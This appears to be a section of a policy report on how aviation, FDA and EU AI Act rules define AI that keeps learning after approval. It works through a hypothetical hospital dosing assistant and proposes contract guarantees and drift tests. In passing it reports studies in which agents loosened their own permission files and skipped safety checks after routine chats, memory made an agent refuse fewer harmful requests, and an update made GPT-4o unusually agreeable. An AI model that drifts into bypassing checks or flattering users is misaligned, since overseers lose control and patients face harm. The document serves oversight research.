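Regulators who approve a product before it goes on sale need to know whether the product in use is still the one they approved. Their definitions in aviation, medicine and EU law separate fixed AI systems from ones that keep learning, and each can serve as a test for the hospital assistant.

This comparison assumes that each regulator has authority over the assistant and requires approval for it. In reality, the US aviation regulator has no authority over hospitals, US law exempts some software that supports clinical decisions, and the strictest EU duties apply only to systems that the law classes as high-risk.

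### Aviation and the designer's control

The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) separates learned AI from learning AI. Learned AI is static in operation. Engineers train it beforehand, and it goes through safety assurance before anyone flies with it. Learning AI changes in operation, so nobody can qualify each version, and assurance has to cover the learning process itself. ACAS X, the latest standard for aircraft collision avoidance, uses risk models built with machine learning, and would be learned AI if those models stay fixed in flight.

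In a footnote, the FAA explains that the critical difference between learned and learning AI is whether the designer directly controls the algorithm or the algorithm adapts in operation. How often the algorithm changes does not determine the category. If a manufacturer records data in flight, trains the model further and releases an update, the product is still learned AI as long as each version goes through assurance. The hospital's assistant, which is trained nightly, is therefore learned AI with very frequent updates if the supplier properly assures each morning's weights before staff use them, and learning AI if the weights are put into use without that check.

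The FAA also expects the developer of learned AI to consider every operating condition the product will meet during its life. The date is one of those conditions, so a date trigger is a fault the developer should have found during the original assurance.

Saved notes are harder to classify because the definitions do not mention stores or retrieval indexes. The assistant could count as a learning system because it adapts to the cardiologist in operation, and the supplier does not control what she asks for. The supplier could instead say that the algorithm is only the model, which it trained beforehand and still controls. The first reading fits the purpose of the distinction better, since nobody can qualify each version of a store that changes with every conversation.

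The FAA's wording also leaves out some systems that do not learn in operation. It describes the static group as "fixed and deterministic", but a language model with fixed weights is not deterministic if its software picks words partly by chance. This is probably loose drafting, because the FAA elsewhere asks for testing methods that suit AI's stochastic (partly random) nature.

The classification could determine which regulations a manufacturer must meet. The FAA expects its existing performance-based regulations to be adequate for learned AI, although it still needs new assurance methods. It treats learning AI as a research topic that may require new regulations, such as recurrent certification. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning similarly covers models frozen at approval and leaves learning in operation for later.

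### The same input and the same result

The US Food and Drug Administration's 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, calls an algorithm "locked" if it gives the same result each time it receives the same input and does not change with use. Its examples are fixed look-up tables, decision trees and complex classifiers.

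Requiring the same result rules out chance as well as learning. Suppose the hospital assistant has fixed weights and no store, and answers each question in its usual way with probability 0.95 and in one other way with probability 0.05. Two runs of a question then match with probability

$$0.95^2 + 0.05^2 = 0.905.$$

If a tester asks 100 such questions twice each, the chance that every pair matches is $0.905^{100}$, or about 1 in 20,000, so the assistant will almost certainly fail even though it has learned nothing. The natural fix is to require that each possible answer have the same probability both times, as the two-history test does.

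Another repair is to count the random numbers that the software draws as part of the input. The assistant then gives the same answer to the same input, apart from small rounding effects. But this makes the result depend on what counts as input. For example, suppose an assistant answers a doctor's question differently on 1 January because the date appears at the top of its context. The assistant is locked if the date counts as input, because the same question with the same date still gets the same answer, but it is not locked if only the question counts.

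A supplier could take this much further and count everything that reaches the model as input, including saved notes. Any system with fixed weights would then be locked, however many notes it had written. The footnote's condition rules this out because saved notes change with use. The date can still safely count as input, since using the system doesn't change it.

An adaptive algorithm is the opposite of a locked one. The FDA divides adaptation into learning, when the algorithm works out how to change its behaviour, and updating, when the manufacturer deploys the changed version. It gives adding new cases to an existing training database as an example of learning. It also lists suiting a specific physician's preferences as one purpose of adaptation. The assistant does this for the cardiologist, although the FDA was probably not thinking of saved notes.

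The two stages, learning and updating, describe nightly training well because the model learns overnight and receives the update in the morning. When a system learns by saving information to a store, both stages happen at the same time.

### Changes agreed in advance

The 2019 paper, which only asked for comments, proposed that manufacturers specify changes before making them. The FDA's final guidance on predetermined change control plans, dated August 2025, now provides for this. A manufacturer submits the plan with its application for the device. The plan describes the intended changes, the method for developing, testing and releasing them, and their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The changes can be automatic and can differ from one hospital to another.

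Under such a plan, the assistant's supplier might promise to release each morning's weights only if the model gives the right dose on at least 490 of 500 test questions, and otherwise to keep the previous version. The supplier can then reject a bad update before anyone uses it, without having to predict what the model will learn overnight.

This works because there is time to test between learning and updating. A saved note takes effect at once unless the supplier adds a test first, as *Memento-Skills* did for each new skill. Al-Tawaha and colleagues found that violations rose as harmless notes accumulated, which testing each note separately would miss. A plan for a store of notes would therefore also need regular tests of the whole store.

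### What the AI Act means by learning

The AI Act is the EU's main law on AI. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the text as amended in July 2026. The amendment left the wording on learning unchanged but postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws, including medical devices.

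Article 3(1) defines an AI system as one that, among other things, "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The word "may" means a fixed system also qualifies. Recital 12, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, links adaptiveness to self-learning capabilities that let a system change while in use. But the Act does not define learning, and its text supports two readings of what happens when the assistant saves a note.

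On the narrow reading, only changes to a model's parameters count as learning. Article 3(29) of the EU AI Act defines training data as data used to fit a system's learnable parameters, and Article 3(33) defines input data as whatever a system bases an output on. A saved note fits the definition of input data. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) take this view of models in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. They argue that when ChatGPT remembers something about a user, only the model's input changes.

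The broad reading covers the whole system. Pacchiardi and colleagues accept in a footnote that the same memory may count as adapting the AI system. The Act's high-risk requirements apply to systems, and Recital 128 describes continued learning as automatically adapting how a system carries out its functions, which an assistant does when it follows a saved preference. The broad reading seems better for a high-risk system, but a supplier could argue for the narrow one.

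The choice matters most for feedback loops. Article 15(4) requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the input for future operations. The hospital's fourth case, in which the assistant's own answers enter the retrieval index, closely fits this description, since it is one of the most direct ways for an output to become an input. Yet a supplier who equates learning with changed weights could argue that the duty does not apply because the system does not "continue to learn".

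Civil aviation is mostly outside these provisions. For the drones and related equipment listed in the Act's annex, Article 108 instead requires the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes certain aviation rules. Those requirements include the one on feedback loops but not the rule on when a changed system needs a new assessment.

### Substantial modification

A high-risk system that has passed its conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements, needs a new one after a substantial modification. Article 3(23) sets the test. Let $F$ mean that the initial assessment foresaw or planned the change, $C$ that the change affects compliance with the high-risk requirements, and $I$ that it alters the intended purpose. Then

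$$\text{substantial modification} = (\text{not } F) \text{ and } (C \text{ or } I).$$

The test for substantial modification does not depend on whether weights changed or experience caused the change. If the supplier silently replaces the model and more answers are wrong, that could be a substantial modification even though the system has learned nothing. A new date is not a substantial modification, because nobody has changed the system.

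Article 43(4) adds a rule for systems that continue to learn. Changes to such a system and its performance are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The documentation must also explain how the system will stay compliant and include test reports on the planned changes. Article 3(23) already excludes foreseen changes, so this rule may mainly clarify what foreseeing requires, and a warning that the assistant will adapt to its users would not be enough.

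A provider probably cannot determine learned changes in advance. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that providers generally cannot predict how a deep learning model will change before seeing the new data. A provider could in theory calculate a limit on how much a given amount of further training can change behaviour, but Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique that does this and are sceptical that one will appear soon. Liu and colleagues' estimates of drift were at least 16 times too low, which supports their view.

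However, a provider can still set limits in advance and discard every update that exceeds them, as in the invented plan for the hospital.

Learning also makes it harder to say who modified the system. Under Article 25, a hospital that makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. Suppose the assistant learns from the hospital's staff in ways the supplier's plan did not cover. The supplier built the learning mechanism and the staff provided the experience, but the article does not settle which of them made the modification.

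Under Article 111, a high-risk system released before the new dates generally comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly. Recital 177 treats such a change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. But a system released before the rules applied may never have had an initial assessment under the Act, and so may have no list of planned changes to compare with what it has learned. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

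### Small updates that add up

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (June 2026), a paper by Daniel Schnurr for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a Brussels think tank, examines changes that are hard to classify. For example, a company might periodically retrain its recruitment software on the latest twelve months of applications, which could shift its accuracy for different groups. Or it might lower the score candidates need to be shortlisted, which changes the risks without changing any code or training data.

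Schnurr observes that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define the initial assessment, because a broad one leaves fewer changes that require reassessment later. He suggests that official guidelines sort changes by where they occur, such as in the model, the surrounding system, the safeguards or the human oversight arrangements. The guidelines would then cover new data sources and revised instructions, whether or not anyone calls them learning. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing its guidelines on substantial modification.

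One of his examples is a hospital with several connected AI systems from different suppliers. One system estimates each patient's risk before surgery. Another monitors patients on the ward and uses looser alarm thresholds for those the first system rated low-risk. The supplier of the risk system then releases an update, covered by its plan, that makes the scores more accurate for elderly patients. The ward monitor now receives scores unlike those its developers validated it on, and may perform worse even though nobody has changed it. This can happen without a substantial modification to either system. The ward monitor has not learned anything either, since any drop in its performance would be a triggered change caused by a new kind of input.

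CERRE recommends that routine updates generally not count as substantial modifications. Companies including Apple and Microsoft, which would benefit from such a rule, supported or gave input to its series of papers. But Schnurr also suggests checking periodically whether many small updates have added up to a substantial modification. He adds that regulators should weigh these checks against the extra work for companies.

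### Measuring the distance from the original

A periodic check needs a measure of how far a system has moved. The Joint Research Centre study proposes two, for deciding when a modified general-purpose model should count as a new one. One compares capability profiles, which give a model's estimated level in several broad abilities. If $C_{o,i}$ is the original model's level in ability $i$ and $C_{a,i}$ is the altered model's, the distance is

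$$d = \sum_i |C_{o,i} - C_{a,i}|.$$

Suppose each of ten updates lowers one ability by 0.1, and the limit on change is 0.5. Comparing each version with the one before it gives a distance of 0.1, so every update passes. Comparing each version with the original gives 0.6 after the sixth update, which is over the limit. Changes in opposite directions can cancel out, so the distance from the original measures the net change, not the total amount of change along the way.

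The other measure compares answers to individual multiple-choice questions. It is called CAPA, short for Chance Adjusted Probability Agreement, and its formula is

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often the two models agree, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. Suppose the questions have four options, both versions get 80% right, and they choose the same option 90% of the time. Independent models would agree on

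$$0.8 \times 0.8 + \frac{0.2 \times 0.2}{3} \approx 0.653$$

of the questions, so $\kappa$ is about 0.71. The accuracy has not changed at all, and the capability profile may not have either, but one answer in ten is different.

Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer capability profiles for general-purpose models because the profiles reflect broad changes and depend less on which questions the tester chooses. The hospital approved particular answers about doses, so it has more reason to compare answers.

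CAPA has a trap for anyone who wants to use it this way. The study recommends calculating agreement from the probabilities that a model gives to each option, and an unchanged model can then score badly against itself. Take a model that always gives 90% to the right option and 10% to the only wrong one. Both $c_{\text{obs}}$ and $c_{\text{exp}}$ are

$$0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82,$$

so $\kappa$ is zero, the score for two independent models. As with the FDA's requirement of the same result, chance looks like change. An evaluator can avoid this by comparing only each model's most probable answer, or by first measuring how the original scores against itself.

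The study treats thresholds as a matter of policy and sets none. It covers only models, not changes to prompts, tools or memory. An evaluator could still apply the comparison of answers to a whole system, with its stores and index in place.

### Liability for what a product learns

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, governs compensation for harm caused by products and applies to those placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A court deciding whether a product was defective must consider, among other things, the effect of any ability to continue to learn or acquire new features after release. The words "acquire new features" could cover an assistant's growing store of notes even if a court decided that saving notes is not learning. The directive's preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for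 harm that behaviour causes. An injured patient's claim may therefore depend little on whether the assistant's weights stayed fixed.

### The hospital cases under each rule

The table assumes that the software always picks the most probable word, so its output doesn't depend on chance. It also assumes that the input includes the date and the current conversation, but not saved notes or retrieved documents.

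| Case | Learning AI, under the FAA's definition? | Locked, under the FDA's 2019 definition? | Substantial modification, under the AI Act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nightly training on corrections | Yes, unless each version first passes assurance | No | Not if the provider planned and documented it |
| Saved note of a preference | Probably | No | Probably not, if the initial assessment covered memory |
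| New guidelines from library staff | Probably not | No, because the same question can get a new answer | Probably not, if the initial assessment covered such additions |
| Own answers in the index | Probably | No | Not if the initial assessment covered it |
| Correction within one conversation | Unclear | Yes | No |
| New date | No | Yes | No |

These rules fit index growth least well. When staff add a guideline, the assistant no longer gives the answers that the assessors approved, but the FAA's definition of learning AI does not apply because the designer's algorithm has not adapted by itself. The FDA's definition covers the change but does not distinguish a librarian's edit from the assistant's own answers. The AI Act's rule on feedback loops does, but only if index growth counts as learning. A durability criterion would settle whether it counts, but none of the three texts contains one.

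## Choosing a definition for a particular guarantee

A hospital that writes its own contract can start from what has to stay true while staff use the assistant, and then choose a definition of learning to fit. People who ask for a system that does not learn usually want at least one of four guarantees:

- Identity: the system in use is the one that the assessors tested.
- Isolation: one user's sessions cannot affect another user's answers.
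- Stability: a named behaviour stays within a tolerance for a stated period.
- Reversibility: the operator can restore the state that the assessors tested.

A system can satisfy one of these guarantees and violate another. If each doctor had a separate copy of the assistant that learned only from that doctor, no doctor could affect a colleague's answers, but every copy could drift. A supplier that replaces the model every week and archives old versions can always restore the September model, even though nobody uses it any more.

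### Identity

An assessor checks identity by comparing the components in use with the tested ones. This extends the comparison used in the weight definition to every component that should stay fixed. The assessor does not need to know why a component changed or whether the change affected any answers.

Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) argue in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* that a safety claim is of little use to people who cannot tell which configuration it describes. They define a configuration to include the weights, prompts, search tools, filters, settings, hardware and serving software. Customers usually know only the product's name, which can stay the same while all of these change. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o unusually agreeable, then reversed the update within four days, without changing the product's name.

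Ristea and Mavroudis also tested whether a more specific name helps. They analysed 11,600 replies from each of six OpenAI model names, four of them dated versions, over two months in 2026. Each reply carried a code from OpenAI identifying the configuration that produced it. Replies from the steadiest name, a dated version of GPT-4o, carried 37 different codes, and the most common code appeared in only 18.8% of them. OpenAI does not publish exactly what the code covers, and a new code may mean only that a different server answered, so these results are not evidence that the weights changed. Still, a customer cannot rely on a dated name as proof that the configuration is the same.

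Attestation gives stronger proof. Tamper-resistant hardware measures the software and weights it has loaded and signs the result. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a prototype that attaches a signed record to every reply, linking the reply to the model's hash and audit score. Running a small model this way cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 on a GPU, the usual chip for such models. Most of the difference arose because the protected hardware had no GPU, and they expect a version with one to cost perhaps five times as much as normal.

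The signed hashes also have to be checked against a reference. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes a public manifest that lists the hashes of the approved model, prompt template, marking scheme and software. The agency signs the manifest before the system goes into use, so the agency cannot later change what counts as approved without anyone noticing.

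A customer whose supplier refuses to cooperate can only resend stored probes and compare the answers with the earlier ones. This gives a probability that the system is unchanged. A supplier who knows the probes could tune a changed system to answer them as before.

### Isolation

An isolation guarantee requires the definition based on dependence, restricted to other people's histories. The tester varies one doctor's sessions, keeps everything else the same, and checks whether the answers a second doctor receives change. The weight definition helps little, because the hash of the weights can match even when information passes between doctors through shared notes.

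In *No Attacker Needed*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran this comparison on an agent that answers questions about hospital records. In their example, one user asks how many patients there were "last year" and explains that this means the past 12 months. The agent stores the explanation in a memory that all users share. When a later user asks the same question but means the calendar year, the agent answers 2 instead of the correct 0, with no sign of the error.

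Such harmless remarks changed 57% to 71% of later users' results across two hospital databases and a Slack workspace. Yang and colleagues chose remarks that could mislead and paired them with related questions, so rates in everyday use are probably much lower. They also rewrote each interaction to remove personal conventions before the agent stored it. This cut the rate from 57% to 6% in the Slack workspace, but only from 71% to 33% on one of the hospital databases, where the shared memory also contained program code from earlier answers.

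Keeping each user's memory separate is more reliable than cleaning a shared memory. According to *Isolated but Exposed* (2026), ChatGPT and Claude tie each memory to one account, while Mem0 keeps everyone's memories in the same database and filters each search by user. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) describes a design that gives each user a separate context and memory, and argues that this stops users from interfering with one another. The argument covers only interference through context and memory. If every account uses weights that the supplier trains nightly on everyone's corrections, one doctor can still affect another.

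Schnabl and colleagues go further and start every session on a fresh virtual machine with no lasting storage. This isolates even the same doctor's sessions from one another, so the assistant could not remember from one session to the next that the cardiologist likes tables.

### Stability

A stability guarantee should cover every cause of changed behaviour, because a wrong dose is just as bad for the patient whether it resulted from learning or from a new date. The guarantee can therefore omit a definition of learning, but it still needs the behavioural tests from the dependence-based definition and the history-by-date test for changes caused by the date.

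Fixed weights are weak evidence of stability. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic*, held everyday 24-turn conversations with agents on the OpenClaw platform, which keeps files of memories, instructions and tool habits between sessions. They scored the changes to those files by how far the changes loosened permission requirements, widened the use of tools or let the agent skip checks. With GPT-5.4 as the model, the score averaged 5.47 after ordinary conversations and between 5.03 and 5.96 after versions with a planted attack. Because the score covers only what the agent wrote in its files, and not its later actions, it is a warning sign that doesn't measure harm.

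The choice of measure decides which changes a stability test can find. Abbas and colleagues propose the share of requests for which the type of outcome differs between two consecutive versions:

$$D_{t,t+1} = \Pr\big[g_t(x) \neq g_{t+1}(x)\big],$$

where $g_t(x)$ is what version $t$ does with request $x$, such as answering it, declining it or passing it to a person. Unlike a comparison of totals, $D$ picks up changes that cancel out. But if the assistant still answers a question and now gives 50 mg instead of 5 mg, $D$ does not change at all. The measure suits a guarantee about refusals, and Abbas and colleagues say that evaluators should pair it with a check on whether the answers are correct.

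### Reversibility

A guarantee of reversibility needs the definition based on durable writes, because the operator must know everything that outlasts a session to restore the system's earlier state. An operator with a complete copy of that state can restore it without working out how experience changed the system's behaviour. Removing one item while keeping the rest is much harder than restoring the whole copy.

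*Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six memory systems on 135 requests to forget something. No system fully complied with more than 1.5% of them. To comply fully, a system had to lose the information, keep unrelated memories, remain able to learn similar facts and withstand several attempts to extract what it had forgotten. Xie and colleagues also ran each conversation without the request, so that a system got no credit for forgetting something it had never stored.

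*Forgetting Without Restarting* (Yao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that deleting the memory record left an agent just as likely to reveal the information if summaries, plans and cached computations remained. When the researchers instead removed the original wording, the agent never repeated the words but still acted on a withdrawn preference in 80% of runs.

Their solution is to return to a saved state from before the information arrived and replay everything since then without it. If it arrived at step $\tau$ of a session with $T$ steps, the agent has to redo

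$$T-\tau+1$$

steps, so removing something that arrived at step 900 of 1,000 takes 101. Yao and colleagues prove that the result is exactly the state of a twin that never saw the information, provided that the software repeats the same random choices and the agent has done nothing irreversible outside the system. The twin also receives the same later messages. In a hospital, a doctor might have asked different questions if the assistant had never known the information, and replaying the session cannot recover those.

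An operator has to restore the weights and the stores together. In *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026), researchers trained models to forget certain material and then gave them access to persistent memory. Scores on that material rose for five of the six models.

### Which guarantee each hospital case breaks

The table is based on three assumptions. The identity guarantee covers the weights, instructions and serving software but lets the notes and index change. The stability guarantee covers doses. The supplier keeps a full copy of the September system.

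| Case | Have the weights changed? | Has experience caused a durable write? | Do answers depend on past experience? | Guarantee it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nightly training on corrections | Yes | Yes | Yes | Identity and isolation, and stability if doses get worse |
| Saved note of a preference | No | Yes | Yes, on the cardiologist's account | None, if the note changes only the layout |
| New guidelines from library staff | No | No, unless staff are responding to the assistant's answers | Only if edits by staff count as experience | Stability, if the assistant misreads them |
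| Own answers in the index | No | Yes | Yes | Isolation, and stability if an error spreads |
| Correction within one conversation | No | No | Only in that conversation | Stability, if the correction is wrong and affects a dose |
| New date | No | No | No | Stability, if it affects a dose |

The saved note counts as learning under two of the definitions but breaks none of the guarantees. The new date can lead to a wrong dose even though it doesn't count as learning under any definition. Reversibility holds in every case only because of the assumption that copies of the weights exist. If the supplier overwrote the September weights on the first night without keeping a copy, nobody could restore them.

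### A specification for the hospital assistant

Suppose the hospital wants all four guarantees for six months. It agrees with the supplier to stop the nightly releases and exclude the assistant's own answers from the index, but it wants to keep the notes about layout. The contract could then read as follows.

| Item | Terms |
|---|---|
| System boundary | The model, its instructions, the guideline index, the search software, the notes and the serving software. The assistant has no access to the web. |
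| Persistent state | Weights and adapters; instructions; index and search rankings; notes and any summaries of them; saved conversations; caches; session counters; scheduled tasks; logs; backups. |
| Who may write to it | The supplier may change the weights, instructions and software only after a new approval. Library staff may edit the index. The assistant may save notes about layout, each readable only from the account of the person who asked. Software may update logs, backups, caches and counters, but none of these may affect answers in a later session. Search rankings stay fixed. |
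| Period | 1 October to 31 March. No conversation lasts more than a day. |
| Conditions held fixed in tests | The probes, the instructions and the servers. Each probe opens a new session, with stores in read-only mode and a simulated date. |
| Behaviour measured | The share of 1,000 dose questions that the assistant answers wrongly, and whether one account's sessions affect another's answers. |
| Tolerance | An increase of 2 percentage points in wrong doses. No effect between accounts. |
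| Evidence | A signed manifest of hashes, checked daily; a log of every write; monthly tests of a used copy; a proof that no account can read another's notes; a trial restoration every three months. |
| What voids the guarantee | An unapproved change to a fixed component, persistent state missing from the list, a gap in the log, or a failed or overdue test. |

The tolerance applies to the upper end of a 95% interval for the increase in errors, to guard against the assistant passing a small test by luck. If the September copy got 20 of the 1,000 questions wrong and the used copy gets 26 wrong, the increase is 0.6 points and the interval reaches 1.9, which is within the 2-point tolerance. With 27 wrong answers, the interval reaches just over 2, and the supplier has not shown that the assistant is within the tolerance.

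The safety team should mark each copy against the guidelines in force at the time, because otherwise the assistant would fail for correctly following a new guideline. The team can also put its 40 most dangerous questions to the assistant on every simulated date in the period. For the 182 days from October to March, this produces 7,280 answers, which software can collect quickly.

If a test fails, the hospital can return to the September copy, but this also brings back September's guidelines. Library staff would have to add the newer ones again, and the team would have to retest before anyone used the assistant on the wards.

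### When a system has to keep learning

Some operators cannot accept fixed weights or a six-month freeze. *Position* argues that agents that still receive a reward signal after release, such as recommendation systems, should continue learning because their environments keep changing. The operator of such a system has to replace the claim that it does not learn with evidence about how learning will change its behavior.

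Pacchiardi and colleagues propose evaluating trajectories, the paths a system's behaviour takes as it accumulates experience. Evaluators would run many copies of the system through long simulated histories. They could script some of these histories, generate others with simulated users who react to the system, and let the system choose some of its own inputs. At regular intervals they would pause learning, test what each copy can do and tends to do, and then resume learning.

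The results would show which behaviours the system can reach and how often it reaches them. Evaluators could use them to train a monitor that forecasts how a deployed copy will change. The hospital's supplier might simulate a year in 200 hospitals, measure dose errors every month, and have the monitor warn a real hospital if its assistant resembles the simulated copies that went wrong. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer this to a full test after every update, which they consider infeasible for a general-purpose system that learns separately from each user.

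They concede that two obstacles could defeat the plan. The first is that learning systems may be chaotic, so that tiny differences grow exponentially, as they do in the weather. Suppose evaluators know an assistant's error rate to within 0.1 points, and this uncertainty doubles every week. After six weeks, the uncertainty is 6.4 points, and measuring ten times more precisely at the start adds only about three weeks of useful forecasts.

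A system may also have several attractors, which are patterns of behaviour that it settles into and rarely leaves. If 1% of histories lead to a harmful one, evaluators who simulate 100 histories have a 37% chance of missing it, and they need about 300 for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. No number of good runs can rule out a harmful attractor, and an attacker can search deliberately for inputs that lead to one.

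Pacchiardi and colleagues think developers may be able to design around both problems. For example, a system could stop accumulating experience when forecasts become unreliable, or a circuit-breaker could pause learning and roll it back. They acknowledge that such measures are voluntary. Also, most current memory systems cannot be rolled back unless the operator has kept complete copies.

Oxford AIGI suggests measures that an operator could combine with trajectory evaluation, though it says none is fully developed. One is a drift bound, which limits how far the deployed system may move from the assessed one before it needs retesting. Ariq and Shahid (2026) built a simple version in *Certified Behavioral Retention for Continual Adaptation with Held-Out Anchors*. Their gate compares the model before and after each update on reserved inputs, and accepts only as much of the update as keeps the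 largest change on any of these inputs within a limit $\varepsilon$. They measure change by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

In a small test on recognising people's activities from phone sensors, the gate reduced forgetting from 1.01 percentage points to zero, but it also lowered final accuracy from 93.0% to 88.5%. A model that stopped learning after its initial training reached 84.4%.

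The budget is looser than it looks. On any one reserved input, an accepted update can change the probability of a correct answer by at most

$$\sqrt{\varepsilon/2},$$

which is 16 percentage points for their budget of 0.05. Over seven nightly updates, each compared only with the one before, these limits add up to more than 100 points, so Ariq and Shahid also recommend a cumulative budget and regular comparison with a fixed reference. Even with the assessed version as the reference, getting the limit down to 2 points would take a budget of 0.0008, which would block far more of the learning.

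Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, avoid the accumulation by setting the limit in advance. They calculate a region around the current weights in which every setting keeps a chosen average, such as the error rate on an earlier task, below a limit. If training moves the weights outside the region, the software moves them back inside, so the number of updates does not matter. A region containing only the original weights would qualify but allow no learning, so the method looks for the largest region it can certify. The guarantee holds only with high probability, because the calculation uses a finite sample of data. The researchers tested the method on tasks such as image recognition and detecting hate speech, which are much easier to score than free-text medical answers. The method also limits only the weights, so the notes can still change.

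Oxford AIGI's proposed update logs would let investigators trace how behaviour changed. Ariq and Shahid's gate already produces such a record, which includes the budget, the inputs tested, the share of the update accepted and the input that changed most. For a store, the log can show the text before and after each write. Xu, Du and colleagues had a second model read these differences and undo dangerous changes. This brought their harm score close to zero but also caused many false alarms.

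Oxford AIGI also proposes separating the stable parts of a system, which would hold its safety behaviour, from the parts that learn. This is easier for files than for weights, because an operator can make a file of safety rules read-only, while nobody knows how to find all the weights responsible for refusals. Even perfect separation may not protect the behaviour. The coding agent that Shao and colleagues tested refused far fewer harmful requests once it had notes to read, although its weights had not changed.

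### If almost every assistant counts as a learner

Under the broadest definition, a system has learned if it remembers a preferred layout or ranks popular documents higher. Someone could object that this label fits nearly every useful assistant and so gives a buyer no information.

The label alone gives a buyer very little information, so a guarantee should grade learning by how many people it affects, how long it lasts and how much it changes. The cardiologist's note affects one person until someone deletes it, and it changes the layout of her answers. Nightly training affects everyone until the next version and could change any answer. A hospital can reasonably allow the note without review and require tests before each release of new weights. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a post on AI agents that learn in use, grades updates similarly, by how far they can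 move a system from its tested version and how easily people can read them. The post's greatest concern is updates that have no limits and that nobody can read, especially if many copies of a system share them.

Scope and duration follow largely from the system's design, but the size of an effect has to be measured with tests, and testers can miss it. In the experiment by Liang and colleagues, someone who had read only the notes about small chores would probably have judged the notes' effect to be small, but the agents later skipped safety checks.

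### If developers move learning elsewhere

A narrow definition has the opposite weakness, because a developer can satisfy it by moving the learning somewhere the definition doesn't cover. A developer may do this without bad intent, since storing text is often cheaper than training. *Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes its continual learning in its full title as "without gradient updates", meaning without the usual way of changing weights, and compares its method directly with ones that do change them. The bank agents of Tablan and colleagues would also pass as frozen, as would a model updated by in-cell learning if the auditor hashed only the released file.

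Learning can also move from memory into weights. *ENGRAM* (2026) describes an agent that does this by training on its stored memories. The software then checks whether the new model does as well without those memories as the old model did with them, and if so deletes them. An auditor who watched only the memory would see it shrink and might conclude that the agent had forgotten something.

The remedy is to list all persistent state, as the hospital's specification does, and to make the guarantee void if anything is missing from the list. The hospital can also test the list by copying only the listed items from a used assistant onto a clean installation and giving both the same probes on the same simulated date. If their answers differ by more than chance, something that affects behaviour is missing from the list. Matching answers are weaker evidence, because a missing item may affect only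 the answers to questions the hospital didn't ask.
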